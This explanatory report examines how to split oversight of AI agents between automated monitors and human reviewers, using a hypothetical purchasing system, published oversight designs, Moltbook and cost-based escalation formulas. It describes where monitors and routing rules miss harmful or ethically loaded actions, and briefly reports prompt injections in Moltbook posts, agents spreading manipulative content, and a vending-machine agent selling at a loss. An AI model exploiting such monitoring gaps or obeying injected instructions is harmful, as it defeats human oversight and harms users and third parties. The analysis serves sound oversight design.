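# Dividing the oversight of AI agents between human reviewers and automated monitors

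## What is being divided, and why not leave it all to people or all to machines?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. There is no agreed definition, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Most definitions include some independent planning and several steps towards a goal that a user has set. Today's agents mostly consist of a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots, inside ordinary software. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. An agent system is one or more agents in a shared environment, together with their tools and permissions.

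Companies that run AI agents need to catch harmful actions, and many plans split that job between automated monitors and human reviewers. An automated monitor is software, often a language model, that checks what agents do and can allow, block or flag it. A human reviewer judges the cases sent on by a monitor, a rule or an agent. Monitors decide some cases and reviewers decide the rest, so these plans divide the authority to decide whether an action may go ahead or should have gone ahead.

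Human supervision and automated monitoring both predate AI agents. Engineers who automated aircraft and chemical plants turned the operator into a supervisor who sets targets, watches the instruments and takes over when something goes wrong. This arrangement is usually called supervisory control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" partly to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm, and partly to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions. Automated monitoring has a precedent in online platforms, where filters pass or remove most posts and send the unclear ones to staff. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which the operator of a highly automated plant loses practice and is least ready when they have to take over. *Engineering Reliable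 Coding Agents* (2026) points out that for software agents this is still an analogy that nobody has properly measured.

### A purchasing system and three events

A hypothetical company makes steel railings and buys its welding gases from outside suppliers. Its AI purchasing agents read stock levels, ask for quotes, bargain with the suppliers' agents, place orders and pay invoices. The company can monitor only its own side of the bargaining.

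The example is slightly more advanced than common practice. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), citing the vendor's own page, reports that Walmart uses agents from the vendor Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government that consulted a selection of firms, found that few deliberately connect agents to one another. Agents that deal with outsiders mostly do narrow jobs under strict limits.

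In one week, oxygen runs low, and an agent reorders forty cylinders from the usual supplier at the contract price, within budget. Then an invoice arrives with new bank details, and an agent prepares a payment to an account not on the approved list. Finally, the oxygen contract comes up for renewal, and a rival supplier offers the same gas for 12% less. A small clinic further up the valley buys its oxygen under the railing company's contract because its own orders are too small to justify the truck, so it would lose its deliveries if the company switched suppliers.

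No company rule forbids the switch. The company owes something to its owners and staff, and arguably to patients who have come to depend on its contract. Reasonable people will disagree about how much. The third event is therefore an ethical dilemma, a case in which serious moral considerations conflict and the written rules do not settle which should take priority.

A routing rule determines whether software or a person decides a case. The company's rule might let through any order under $5,000 from an approved supplier and send everything else to the purchasing manager. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which routine work proceeds within limits that the designers declare beforehand, and a person steps in at preset checkpoints or in response to signals such as unusual behaviour and mounting cost. Escalation means sending a case to a reviewer or body with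 more authority. For example, the manager might send the clinic case to the board if it seems too serious to settle alone. The handoff includes both sending a case from the monitor to a person and returning the verdict to the agent system.

This rule correctly lets the reorder through. The payment hardly needs a monitor, since the payment software can refuse any account that is not on the list. In the third event, the manager will see the switch if the rival happens to be a new supplier, though perhaps only as a question about the rival's credentials. If the rival is already on the approved list and each order stays below $5,000, the switch goes through just as the reorder did.

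More automated checking of the usual kind would not help the clinic. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language-model agents, without the approval layers and human sign-off used in real procurement systems. The weakest class of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle class and none for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend automated profit verification for the weak models, which is sensible and inexpensive, but the switch to the cheaper supplier would easily pass that check.

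### Miss rate, false alarm rate and base rate

How well a monitor serves its reviewers depends on three numbers. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that a monitor or reviewer lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that they flag or block.

Suppose the company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. Give the monitor a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 2%. (All these figures are invented.) It catches nine of the ten harmful actions, and it also flags about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The reviewer therefore opens about 209 cases to find nine real ones, or roughly one in twenty-three. In general, with base rate b, miss rate m and false alarm rate f, the share of flagged cases that are really harmful is

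b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f).

When harm is rare, the reviewer's workload depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Catching every harmful case would add only one case to the queue, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.2% would shrink the queue to about 29 cases, nearly a third of them real. Computer security offers indirect evidence of what working through the longer queue might be like. In the opinion piece *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and put burnout in the profession at 71%.

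The company has to measure its own false-alarm and miss rates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people judge the flagged cases to estimate false alarms, and a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate misses. Misses are hard to estimate this way. In the example, only one of the 9,791 unflagged actions is harmful, and a random sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of containing it, so the company would need many days of samples to get a useful estimate.

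Whether a payment went to an approved account is a matter of fact, but in a dilemma, such as whether to drop the clinic's supplier, people disagree about which actions count as harmful. A monitor therefore has no miss rate on dilemmas until somebody has decided what the right answers were.

### Before, during and after the action

A person can approve an agent's action before it happens, watch the agent live with the power to stop it, or review the record afterwards. IMDA sets out four levels of human involvement along these lines. At the strictest, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can also step in at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only for critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. At the loosest, the agent needs no approval, and someone may audit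 its actions later.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses three common labels for human oversight and identifies a drawback of each kind. Approval beforehand ("in the loop") gives the strongest control, but it is slow, and reviewers start to rubber-stamp when the volume is high. Live supervision ("on the loop") is efficient as long as the supervisor stays vigilant, which people tend not to do for long. Setting objectives and reviewing overall performance ("over the loop") scales well, but reviewers find individual harm late.

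Requiring approval before the doubtful payment keeps the money in the bank. A live supervisor has to notice the payment before it settles, and needs some signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, since the first payment to an honest new supplier also looks odd. An auditor who finds the payment a month later may still recover the money, but one who finds the oxygen switch a month later cannot undo its effects on the clinic during that month. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes the general point about emergency controls: a stop switch depends on triggers specified in advance, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state, which an irreversible action may not leave.

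Reviewers at different points also see different things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in its execution. For example, the manager who approves "move the oxygen contract to the cheapest qualified supplier" will not see a wrong digit in an account number, while the clerk who watches payments will see the digit but nothing about the clinic.

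Most proposals therefore combine the three. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes matching the type of oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. Relaxing approval seems reasonable for reorders but less so for dilemmas, because ten thousand faultless reorders are very little evidence of how an agent will handle the clinic.

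### People alone, or machines alone

The simplest objection to leaving everything to people is volume. At one minute per action, reviewing the railing company's 10,000 daily actions would take 167 hours, or the working day of about twenty-one reviewers, who would spend nearly all of it reading harmless reorders. The company could hire them, but their wages would use up much of the saving that led it to use agents, a cost that Gardhouse and colleagues also note. Hiring more reviewers would help less with speed. Reid and colleagues argue that a failure can spread through linked agents faster than a person can intervene, and that escalation procedures designed for a human pace become overloaded. Hiring would also do little to keep reviewers attentive. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve so many requests that they stop looking closely at them (approval fatigue), and who accept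 the machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias). Their position paper relies on older automation research and on developers' accounts of their own work, so the effect on people who oversee agents is likely but has not been well measured.

Leaving everything to machines has different problems, most obviously error. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) accepts that AI monitors may be the only ones able to keep up, but notes that they are open to the same failures as the agents they watch, and that trust in them makes any failure spread further. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude ran an office vending machine at a loss, selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to staff who asked. A later version, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall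 Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. This was one shop with trivial losses, and because the models and the supervision improved at the same time, it cannot show what the second agent contributed. It does show that an AI supervisor that looks adequate in one place can fail in another. Disputed values are another problem, since an agent may serve its user faithfully and still hurt a third party, as Kolt stresses, and the clinic is a third party. Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable responsible party for every agent, because dismissal and liability do not deter software.

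The argument from error supports human review only where people make fewer errors than monitors, or at least different ones. The argument from accountability is weaker than it looks, because the company could make a director answerable for everything the agents do without that director ever reviewing a case. The argument from disputed values most directly supports having a person judge a particular case, but it depends on the case reaching a person.

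### Routine or ethical, easy or hard

How hard a case is and whether it raises an ethical question are separate matters, so giving monitors the easy cases and people the hard ones won't reliably send the ethical cases to people. Comparing five bids with different currencies, delivery dates and penalty clauses is hard but raises no moral question. The oxygen renewal does raise one, but it is an easy purchasing decision because the gas is the same, the price is lower and the supplier is approved. An agent could recommend the switch with great confidence, so no person would review it under a rule that sends people only uncertain cases.

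There is some evidence that AI agents can be confident about cases that still need a person, though it is indirect because it comes from medicine. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a healthcare system in which layers of AI agents check one another's reasoning and refer certain cases to clinicians. The agents often reported higher confidence in the cases they referred. When a case went to a clinician despite confidence above 0.90, the system had mostly rated its risk as high or critical. The same system produced that rating, so the result depends on the software recognising risky cases. A purchasing agent could miss the risk in the oxygen contract, because it lies outside anything the agent would normally look up.

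Even the plain reorder can become harmful. During a regional shortage, an order for forty cylinders may take the ones that the clinic needed, even though it is at the contract price, within budget and looks the same as last month's.

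## How do existing proposals divide the work?

Published plans for dividing oversight differ on how a case reaches a person, what happens to the action in the meantime, and whether people should spend their time on individual cases at all. Four designs cover most of the range: one for markets in which agents trade, one for medical questions, one for companies staffed largely by agents, and a philosophical argument for setting limits beforehand. Only the medical design comes with experiments. (Some companies also monitor agents in daily use, as Anthropic does with the auto mode of its coding tool Claude Code and OpenAI does with its internal agents, but these are working systems and not general plans.)

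### Hold the transaction, then ask

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Virtual Agent Economies* that people will often be unable to supervise AI agents in real time and that AI systems must do the first round of judging. They fear that agents trading with one another faster than people can follow could cause something like the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden and severe market collapse that automated trading programs are thought to have set off. The researchers all work at Google DeepMind, which develops such agents.

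One proposal for overseeing AI agents in a market has three tiers. Automated monitors watch the market continuously, enforce basic rules and flag anomalies that suggest fraud, manipulation or a risk to the whole system. Flagged issues can go to automated adjudicators, which may place a temporary hold on an account or a transaction while they gather data. Human experts see only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases.

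This design works well for the railing company's doubtful invoice. A monitor flags the new bank details. An adjudicator holds the payment and collects the supplier's earlier invoices and the message announcing the change. If the sum is large, a person then looks at the file. The hold is the most useful idea in the proposal, because it gives a slow reviewer time to decide before the system finishes acting.

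Holds can do harm, though. A late payment annoys a supplier, while a late oxygen delivery stops the welding and could leave the clinic short. The proposal sets no limit on how long a hold may last and has no plan for when no expert is free. It also doesn't define "complex", "novel" or "high-stakes", though software would have to apply those words before any person saw the case. The paper's closing recommendations no longer include adjudicators as a separate tier. Automated protocols contain the harm, and human reviewers become the second tier. People come last in both versions, but the paper leaves unclear whether anything weighs the evidence between the alarm and the reviewer.

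The design also depends on tamper-proof records. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent action recorded on a cryptographically secured ledger, with audit trails in a standard format that lets a human or AI investigator trace a failure to its cause. They list seven possible causes, including a faulty underlying model, a malicious user request and an attack by another agent, and different parties might be liable for each. Such a ledger would help greatly with the invoice but less with the oxygen contract, because it would record the switch of suppliers accurately and contain nothing about the clinic.

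Nobody has tested the arrangement. Tomašev and colleagues say that theory alone is not enough and recommend supervised pilot projects on limited problems, such as running a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles.

### Three tiers of AI clinicians

Researchers at MIT, Google Research, Harvard Medical School and Seoul National University Hospital built *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, the healthcare system whose agents often reported high confidence in the cases they referred to clinicians. Its three tiers consist entirely of language models instructed to play roles, sometimes including an "ethicist". One language model reads the case and lists the expertise it needs, and another assigns each expert to a tier. Up to three agents do the initial screening, up to two carry out a specialist review, and one handles the critical or ambiguous cases.

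Each agent returns a risk rating from low to critical, a confidence score between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and a decision on whether to escalate the case. A yes from any one agent, or from the tier's joint discussion, is enough to propose sending the case up a tier. The tier above can refuse and return the case with comments. The upper tiers accepted 85.0% of the proposals from the screening tier and 70.1% of those from the specialists. Another model then reads everything and writes the final assessment. The system can request a human clinician once the AI tiers have finished.

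The confidence score measures how sure an agent is of its *risk rating*, which helps explain why high confidence is linked to requests for a human. An agent that is quite certain a case is critical reports high confidence and escalates, because it is instructed to escalate high-risk cases as well as uncertain ones. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* interprets the link as a sign that the system can identify cases needing human judgement. That may be so, but the instructions alone would produce much the same pattern.

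In one worked case, a doctor has prescribed the wrong medication to a 21-year-old dialysis patient and asks the system for a short text message apologising to her. The system calls for a pharmacist, an internist and an expert in ethics or risk management. The agents rate the risk as high and then critical, and the final answer recommends investigating the error at once, reporting it to regulators and consulting a lawyer. This is a sensible response to the medication error. But the system can rate cases only by risk, and the request also raises the moral questions of what a doctor owes a patient after a mistake and whether a text message is a decent way to admit it.

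The researchers compared the system with single models and with other multi-agent arrangements on five safety benchmarks. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system came first on all five. It gave appropriate answers to 64.6% of difficult medical prompts, compared with 60.6% for a method in which several models debate, but the error margin on the system's score was 3.8 points, nearly as large as its lead. On triage questions it scored 62.0%, and the next best methods scored 57.1%. It led by about a point on two other benchmarks. The fifth result, on MedSafetyBench, is hard to use because the paper describes the measure as a harmfulness score on which lower is safer, but then treats the highest score as the best.

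The triage benchmark is the most relevant to ethical dilemmas, but it measures only whether a system can follow a prescribed ethic. Each answer option expresses an attribute such as fairness, utilitarianism or risk aversion, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the attribute specified in the question. The benchmark doesn't test whether the system can tell which ethic should prevail, or when to ask someone.

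Six doctors each worked through twenty triage scenarios. They made their own decision first, then saw the agents' assessments and the system's recommendation, which they rated and could comment on. The system was right in eight cases without the doctors' feedback and in twelve with it, and the feedback made no correct answer wrong. Doctors working alone were right 51.8% of the time on average, so the system with feedback did slightly better than the average doctor but still got eight cases wrong.

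The improvement amounts to four cases. If feedback were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct it, all four changes would be improvements one time in sixteen, so chance could explain the result. The doctors' ratings are perhaps more informative. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean none, the doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case needed human oversight (0.61), less on whether the system's output was appropriate (0.26), and hardly at all on whether it had dealt with the main safety risks (−0.10). The rating form also stated that the system had recommended human oversight, so the answers cannot show how often it failed to request oversight when it was needed.

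In two further experiments, removing the screening agents lowered the MedSafetyBench score more than removing either of the higher tiers, and putting the strongest models in the screening tier worked almost as well as using them throughout. The scoring problem makes the size of these effects uncertain. The argument for a strong screening tier is still persuasive, because a case that it clears never reaches the expert above it. A company that hires excellent reviewers but economises on the monitor may therefore be misallocating its money.

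### A charter and a committee

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, gives people a larger role at the start. He uses "logic monopoly" to describe an agent that plans its own work, carries it out and then judges the result. To remedy this, he proposes a system based on constitutional government, in which agents negotiate the rules for each task, ordinary software executes the task within those rules, and people adjudicate.

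Under this design, the railing company would submit "renew the oxygen contract" as a job. Agents representing finance, compliance and engineering would check that it is feasible and split it into tasks. They would then agree on who may do what, with which tools, and with what penalties for failure. The agreement becomes a smart contract, a program that enforces its own terms. It is stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed so that no single party can rewrite it. Before the contract takes effect, another agent checks it against the System Charter, a statement of values, goals and ethical norms written by a Human Committee of stakeholders, ethicists and legal experts. While the work runs, monitors compare what the agents do with what the contract permits. They can freeze an agent with its memory intact so that human auditors can inspect it.

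The committee also decides some individual cases. If the agents cannot agree within a set time, a mediating agent tries to narrow the dispute. If that fails, the committee can impose a decision, override particular terms or end the job.

Agreement between the agents can be a problem too. The charter authorises intervention when they agree on something technically efficient but "ethically deviant", which is closer to a moral trigger than anything in the medical or market designs. But the deviation is hard to notice, since much of the checking falls to software that consults a machine-readable version of the charter. The check might work if the charter had a clause about outsiders who depend on the company's contracts and the agents had information about the clinic. Otherwise finance, compliance and engineering would quickly agree on the cheaper gas, and the committee would have no deadlock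 or breach to consider.

Ruan's evidence is a worked example in which agents reconcile a bank's accounts across currencies and jurisdictions. The example shows how the parts would fit together, but nobody has run it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Ruan acknowledges that his tables matching problems to remedies show that the design is internally coherent, not that it is externally valid. He also has an interest in the design's adoption, because he works for the NetX Foundation and the design's economy runs on a token called NETX.

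A companion paper, *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), addresses the risk that the members of any committee may not act. If the human adjudicators fail to respond to a warning, software automatically freezes the suspect work. Agents that perform badly also gradually lose assignments, whether or not anyone intervenes. *AgentCity* also describes a pre-registered experiment, with its plan fixed in advance, in which 50 to 1,000 agents share a limited pool of resources. The experiment is meant to test whether making each agent answerable to a human owner leads the whole group to behave well. It does not test whether a committee would decide the clinic's case well.

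### Limits set beforehand

Perhaps people should not judge cases at all. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight by intervention has a structural limit with agents, because approving each action defeats the purpose of delegating, and reviewing patterns afterwards comes too late to prevent harm that builds up from many small steps.

One proposal gives the example of an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Its principal (the person on whose behalf it acts) owes different duties of confidentiality to students, collaborators and journalists. If she had to check every message, she would be doing the job herself again. A monthly summary would not be detailed enough to show whether the agent had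 respected those duties.

Baum and colleagues propose that the human reviewer write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda contains rules and constraints, the values behind them, and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. The agent then works alone within it. Afterwards, the reviewer inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda for the next round.

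The argument builds on the theory of supervisory control, in which Thomas Sheridan divided the human supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Because vigilance fades, Baum and colleagues shift effort from monitoring to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. They also argue that the values need to be written down. A manager can leave much unsaid to an employee who has absorbed the organisation's ways and can explain, when asked, why something matters, but an AI agent has no comparable history, and a conversation may not change how it behaves.

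Philosophers of action distinguish *proximal* reasons, which are close to a particular action, from *distal* reasons, which are broader and more remote. The reason to brake now is proximal, and the plan to get home safely rather than quickly is distal. A self-driving car can respond correctly to every proximal reason on the road and still fail to follow the driver's plan. In the oxygen renewal, the purchasing agent gets the price, stock level and budget right, but the company's wish to be a decent neighbour, if it has one, is a distal reason that would not come up in any single order.

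Baum and colleagues call this view complementary to case-by-case review, and their agenda includes tripwires and uncertainty thresholds that bring the principal back in. Their proposal differs from the other designs mainly in where most of the human effort should go. A stricter version, in which people only set limits and never judge a case, would almost by definition do badly on ethical dilemmas.

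The agenda could still contain a rule such as "ask me before ending an arrangement that someone outside the company relies on". That would send the oxygen contract to the purchasing manager, provided that the agent could find out about the clinic. The manager could then consider the matter without the pressure of an expiring discount. But if nobody thinks of the rule beforehand, the manager learns about the clinic only at the inspection stage, when improving the agenda can help only in later cases. Baum and colleagues allow for such failures in specifying the agenda, and for others in translating it for the machine, getting the agent to comply, and inspecting the results. Their account is philosophical, and they report no trial of it.

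### The four designs compared

| | Tomašev and colleagues | *Tiered Agentic Oversight* | Ruan | Baum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers escalation to a person** | Complexity, novelty or high stakes, after an automated flag | Mostly a high or critical risk rating from the AI agents | Deadlock between agents, or a suspected breach of the charter | Whatever conditions the principal wrote into the agenda |
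| **When the human acts** | After software has contained the problem | After the AI tiers have finished | Beforehand (charter), during the work (deadlocks, freezes) and afterwards (audits) | Beforehand and afterwards; during the work only if a condition applies |
| **While a case waits** | Temporary hold on the account or transaction | No action to hold, since the cases are written questions | A deadlocked job does not start; a suspect agent freezes | Depends on the agenda |
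| **Who has the last word** | Human experts, on the few cases that reach them | A language model writes the final assessment; doctors' feedback changed it in the study | The Human Committee | The principal, who sets and revises the agenda |
| **Tests** | None; the paper recommends pilots | Five benchmarks; six doctors on twenty scenarios | None; a worked example on paper | None; a philosophical argument |

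Engineering proposals often specify more exactly what happens while an action waits for human review. In *Beyond Autonomy* (2026), a framework for business software, any action whose risk exceeds a threshold stops in a "pending approval" state, which survives a system restart and lasts until a person confirms the action. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, sends actions that fail a policy check to a person for review, and these review requests can expire. If the owner freezes an agent, the protocol rejects all of that agent's pending requests.

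These details determine what happens to the railing company when the purchasing manager is on holiday. If requests wait indefinitely, the oxygen runs out. It also runs out if requests expire and expiry means refusal, though the record is clearer. If silence counts as consent, the company keeps receiving oxygen but also pays the fraudulent invoice. No single default suits all three of the company's events, so a sensible plan would set the default by type of action. It would refuse payments to new accounts and continue the oxygen supply under the old contract.

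It is fairly easy to show that software can hold an action for approval. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of controls for robots, compared a system that required human approval for high-risk requests with the same system without that requirement. The first blocked every unapproved request and the second let them all through, a result nearly guaranteed by how the systems were defined. The approvals were random computer-generated signals, and the study states that it did not evaluate human judgement. The twenty scenarios in *Tiered Agentic Oversight* are thin evidence for any of the four designs, but unlike the robot study, they involve people making decisions.

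### Stand-ins for an ethical dilemma

None of the four designs treats an ethical dilemma as a trigger in itself. Their triggers are other properties, which a serious moral case may lack. Tomašev and colleagues use stakes, novelty and complexity. The oxygen switch would score low on all three because the company's software would treat it as a small, familiar and simple purchase.

The medical system defines safety more broadly, to include professional ethics, and it can recruit an "ethicist", but only if another model first judges that the case needs one. The ethicist's opinion then goes to the next tier with a risk rating. A dispute between a patient's family and the doctors about continuing treatment might well be rated high-risk, while a polite request that raises an awkward question of fairness might not.

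Ruan's charter explicitly covers ethics, but a breach of a written norm is nearly the opposite of a dilemma, in which the norms conflict or don't cover the case. Deadlock seems a more promising signal of a dilemma. When serious considerations conflict, agents assigned to different interests might fail to agree, which would send the case to the committee. This requires an agent for each interest, and in the railing company's system no agent represents the clinic. The normative agenda of Baum and colleagues could include a moral trigger, but they leave its content entirely to the principal.

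A fifth proposal, *Think Before You Act* (2026), comes closer. It describes an agent that checks each intended action against its rules and suspends the action if a rule forbids it outright, if it is irreversible, or if the agent is still uncertain after reasoning about whether it is permissible. The agent then sends a person a description of the action, the rules that triggered the escalation, and its reasoning about permissibility.

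Uncertainty about what is *permissible* is a better signal for moral cases than uncertainty about what is cheapest or most accurate, but it is still a proxy. An ambiguous expenses policy would make an agent uncertain without raising any moral question, and an agent that found nothing wrong with switching suppliers would report no uncertainty. The condition about irreversible actions might catch the oxygen contract if the new supplier required a fixed term, but it would then catch every other fixed-term contract too. The message to the reviewer also includes a field for the rule that triggered the escalation, and in a dilemma there may be no such rule.

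Designers have a practical reason for using stand-ins such as the sum of money involved or how far an order departs from earlier ones. Software can measure these, and a company can check afterwards whether the measurements were correct. A company could check a trigger for dilemmas this way only after people had agreed on which cases were dilemmas.

### Moltbook: a very large agent system with little working moderation

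Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that resembles Reddit, launched in late January 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that agents register with a software key, join topic communities, post, comment and vote, and earn a reputation score called karma. People may watch. The homepage at one point listed more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments. But Ruan, citing an early analysis, reports that only roughly 90,700 of about 770,000 registered agents were active in the first three weeks.

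The site had the tools that human communities use to moderate themselves, but they had little effect. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents hardly ever downvoted posts, that karma had little connection with the quality of an agent's writing, and that there was no evidence of agents enforcing community norms on one another. Agents therefore met little resistance when they spread hateful or manipulative material. On a site for people, downvotes and complaints give moderators an easy first signal of what to review. On this evidence, a plan that relied on agents for that signal would get very little of it.

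These findings concern moderation by the agents themselves. They don't show whether the platform also removed posts or, if it did, how it divided cases between software and staff, so Moltbook is weak evidence about divided oversight. Because the voting tools went unused, the site also had no moderated part to compare with the rest. *Form Without Function* can therefore describe what happened without effective moderation, but it cannot estimate how much harm moderation would have prevented.

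*When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got round Moltbook's check meant to admit only agents and ran high-volume spam campaigns, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the platform as having no human users in the interaction. Some of the spam posts contained prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text in the hope that an agent will obey them. Genuine agents were not independent, since their owners wrote the files that set their beliefs, personality and posting rules. A harmful post might therefore come from a badly behaved model, an owner who asked for it, or a person posing as an agent, and a moderator would need to respond differently to each.

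People also used the agents on Moltbook for other work, such as personal assistance and coding, and some agents presumably kept their permissions for that work while they browsed the site. An injected instruction in a post could therefore lead an agent to act in its owner's email or accounts. Moltbook's moderators could at most have removed the post, so only a monitor on the owner's side could have stopped the action.

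## How should a system decide which cases go to a person?

A system should send a case to a person when the person is likely enough to make a better decision than the software would alone. That depends on how likely the action is to be harmful, how bad each kind of mistake would be, and how often the reviewer is wrong. Decision theory combines these factors in a short rule, and most of the triggers that designers use roughly approximate one part of that rule.

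### The cost of allowing, blocking and asking

Suppose a monitor estimates that an action has probability p of being harmful. Let A be the cost of allowing a harmful action, B the cost of blocking a harmless one, and R the cost of a review, including the delay. The reviewer has a miss rate m and a false alarm rate f. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected losses are:

- allow: pA
- block: (1 − p)B
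- review: R + pmA + (1 − p)fB

The system should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The expected cost of review has three terms because the company pays for the reviewer's time in every case and still bears the cost when the reviewer wrongly allows or wrongly blocks an action. Review has a lower expected cost than allowing when p is above (R + fB) / ((1 − m)A + fB), and a lower expected cost than blocking when p is below ((1 − f)B − R) / ((1 − f)B + mA).

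As an invented example, suppose wrongly allowing an action counts as a loss of 100, wrongly blocking one as a loss of 1, and each review as a loss of 0.5. The reviewer misses 20% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. If an action has a 1% chance of being harmful, the average loss is 1.00 for allowing it, 0.99 for blocking it and 0.75 for reviewing it, so the company should send it to a reviewer. Review has the lowest average loss only when the chance of harm is between about 0.7% and 2.1%. Without asking a reviewer, the company should allow actions below that range and block those above it.

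The band is narrow because a wrong block costs so little in this example. If a wrong block costs 20, as it might when the order is for oxygen that the welders need, the band for review runs from about 1.9% to 47%. People are most useful where wrongly blocking an action and wrongly allowing it would both cost a lot.

The reviewer's quality matters just as much. At the original costs, review is never worthwhile if the reviewer misses more than about 44.5% of harmful actions. That rules out a reviewer who misses 86.4%, a rate researchers have measured in people. If the cost of a wrong block is set to 20, however, even that reviewer is worth consulting when p is between about 10% and 18%.

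Simpler versions of the rule ignore the reviewer's mistakes. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) calculates that an agent should hand over a decision when its chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of review to the cost of an error. If a review costs 0.5 and an error costs 100, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.5% sure. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior AI agent that can call on a senior one, and replaces the 1 with the senior's chance of being right. If that chance is 80%, then at the same costs a junior that has finished its own work should ask only when it is less than 79.5% sure.

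### When reviewers run out of time

The calculations so far cover one case at a time and use a fixed price per review. In practice, reviewers' time is limited. Suppose, again with invented figures, that agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 50 are harmful. A strict monitor, which flags an action only on strong evidence, misses 10% of the harmful actions and flags 2% of the harmless ones. It produces 244 alerts a day, 45 of them for harmful actions. At two minutes per alert, reviewing them takes one person a full working day.

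The company then installs a more sensitive monitor that misses only 4% of harmful actions but flags 8% of harmless ones. It produces 844 alerts, 48 of them real. If the reviewer can still read only 244 alerts, and reads them in no order of priority, about 14 of the 48 harmful actions will be among them. The company is less safe than before, because a reviewer who misses a fifth of those 14 stops only 11 harmful actions, compared with 36 under the strict monitor.

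That result assumes that the system allows flagged actions the reviewer doesn't get to. Blocking them would stop more harm but also hold up about 566 harmless actions a day. The better choice depends on the costs. If a wrong block costs only 1, the company should block every action either monitor flags and do without the reviewer, since even the sensitive monitor's alerts are real 5.7% of the time and review stops being worthwhile at 2.1%. If a wrong block costs 20, alerts from both monitors are worth reviewing, and allowing the actions behind the sensitive monitor's unread alerts costs less than blocking them.

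Ranking the queue fixes most of the problem. If both monitors are the same software with the alarm set at different levels, every action gets a score, and a reviewer who starts with the highest scores opens the same 244 cases as before and finds the same 45 harmful actions. The extra 600 alerts do no harm, but they aren't much use because only three of them (0.5%) are real. That is too few to justify a review at either set of costs, even if the reviewer has spare time.

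The system should rank cases by the expected saving from review, not just by the probability of a loss. A 2% chance of losing $50,000 should come before a 20% chance of losing $500. Ranking also requires a monitor that gives informative scores, because reviewers can't tell from a flag alone which case to look at first.

Reviewers' time is limited, so the system adds a shadow price, the value of the best other use of that time, to the cost of each review. If a full queue raises the cost from 0.5 to 5, the band in the example with costly blocks shrinks from 1.9–47% to about 7.4–36%. *Queue & AI* (2026) models the same effect with a threshold for checking an AI output that is low when reviewers have spare time and rises with congestion, because every minute spent on one case delays all those behind it. An action that would be reviewed at a quiet time may therefore go unchecked when reviewers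 are busy.

When cases arrive faster than reviewers can finish them, the queue keeps growing. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) proposes then allowing the software a somewhat higher error rate so that it refers fewer cases. This controls the queue, but the safety standard then depends partly on staffing levels, and a company that takes this approach should at least know that.

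### From the reject option to learning to defer

The mathematics goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 studied when a character-recognition machine should decline to answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, summarise the approach that grew out of his work, usually called the reject option. If the penalty is 1 for an error and a constant c for declining, the machine should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold is the same rule in different units. The rule does not depend on what happens after the machine declines.

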